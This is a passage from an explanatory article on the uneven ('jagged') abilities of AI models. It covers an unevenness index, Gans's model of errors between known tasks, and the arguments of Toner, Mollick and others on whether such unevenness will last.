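The paper illustrates the method with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average on the competition and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.91. By this measure, the newer model was less jagged, mainly because it had improved on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present this only as an example, since two tests are far too few for a general conclusion.

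The index also depends on how much people vary and how difficult the tests are. A perfect score would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the 15-question mathematics competition, but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore have an index of 0.47, even though it had no weaknesses on either test.

Unevenness between subjects is also different from brittleness within a subject. A model could be equally good at mathematics and visual puzzles, with an index of zero, and still fail whenever someone rewords a question. The index would reflect this brittleness only if the list of tasks included small variations of the same problem.

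### Errors between known points

An economic model by Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, deals with errors on neighboring tasks. Gans represents tasks as points on a line. The system knows the right answers at some randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer changes erratically along the line, so the estimates become less certain as the distance from the known points grows. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

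d(X − d)/X,

which is largest in the middle and averages X/6.

Users encounter long gaps out of proportion to their number. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. With randomly scattered points, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average gap. A company that tested its system once in every gap would therefore underestimate the errors users experience.

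Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the long ones still make up 80% of the distance. Similarly, in Gans's model, larger AI systems with more known points make smaller errors, but the errors are as uneven as before relative to their average. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

The same mathematics supports a more optimistic conclusion if users care about a fixed level of error. Let λ be the number of known points per unit of length, and suppose a gap is too long to be safe if it exceeds L. The share of tasks that fall in unsafe gaps is then

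(1 + λL) e^(−λL).

If L is twice the average gap, this is 41%. Doubling the number of known points reduces it to 9%, and doubling again reduces it to 0.3%. Intolerable errors almost vanish even though relative unevenness stays the same.

This fast decline depends on new points falling evenly across all tasks. When data have a long tail, most new examples land near old ones and the rare regions fill slowly. Gans notes that uneven coverage would leave some regions persistently hard. The model also describes errors that grow gradually with distance, so it explains unevenness better than it explains sudden failures when the wording changes.

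### Whether the unevenness will last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives four reasons to expect AI systems to remain uneven. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but no one can quickly check a business strategy. Some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into a prompt. Toner's colleague who manages university grants, for example, has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Only some systems face opponents who try to make them fail. Finally, physical work and hands-on experience are harder to automate than work at a screen.

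The progress on ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with all four of Toner's reasons. She would expect rapid improvement on its games because a program can score them automatically, the model can read the whole screen as text, and there is no human opponent or physical equipment. But her reasons mostly concern weakness, not brittleness. A system that plans every event badly is obviously unreliable, and its users will soon stop asking it to plan events. Only the argument about opponents directly predicts sharp failures.

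Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, also expects AI's abilities to remain uneven. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, he argues that one weakness can hold back an otherwise excellent system. In one study, a system based on GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. It could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so the process still needed a person. Mollick considers memory a major weakness because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks.

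He adds that such weaknesses can vanish suddenly, because companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, better handling of memory within a game nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But the improvement did not give the model a lasting memory, so it would have to rediscover the rules the next time it played the same game.

Mollick describes an opposing view from Tomas Pueyo, who thinks the general growth of AI ability will outpace the unevenness. In this view, an AI system may always be worse at some tasks than others, but this hardly matters once it is better than people at all of them. Gans's calculation with a fixed tolerance gives this view some mathematical support. Morris and colleagues, who expect jaggedness to last, accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

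Astra is the best evidence for this optimistic view, because it learned the rules of unfamiliar games during the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who calls its performance a "meaningful step change". A system that learns new rules quickly needs less training data for each condition, so its failures could disappear instead of moving to rarer cases. This would differ from progress in Gans's model, where gaps are filled slowly.

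So far, this progress has appeared mainly in small worlds with fixed rules, while the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured on open-ended tasks has persisted through two years of new models. Running their tests on Astra would show whether its ability to learn new rules also makes it more dependable. If so, it should succeed on the same GAIA tasks in all five attempts and lose little accuracy when someone rewords them.
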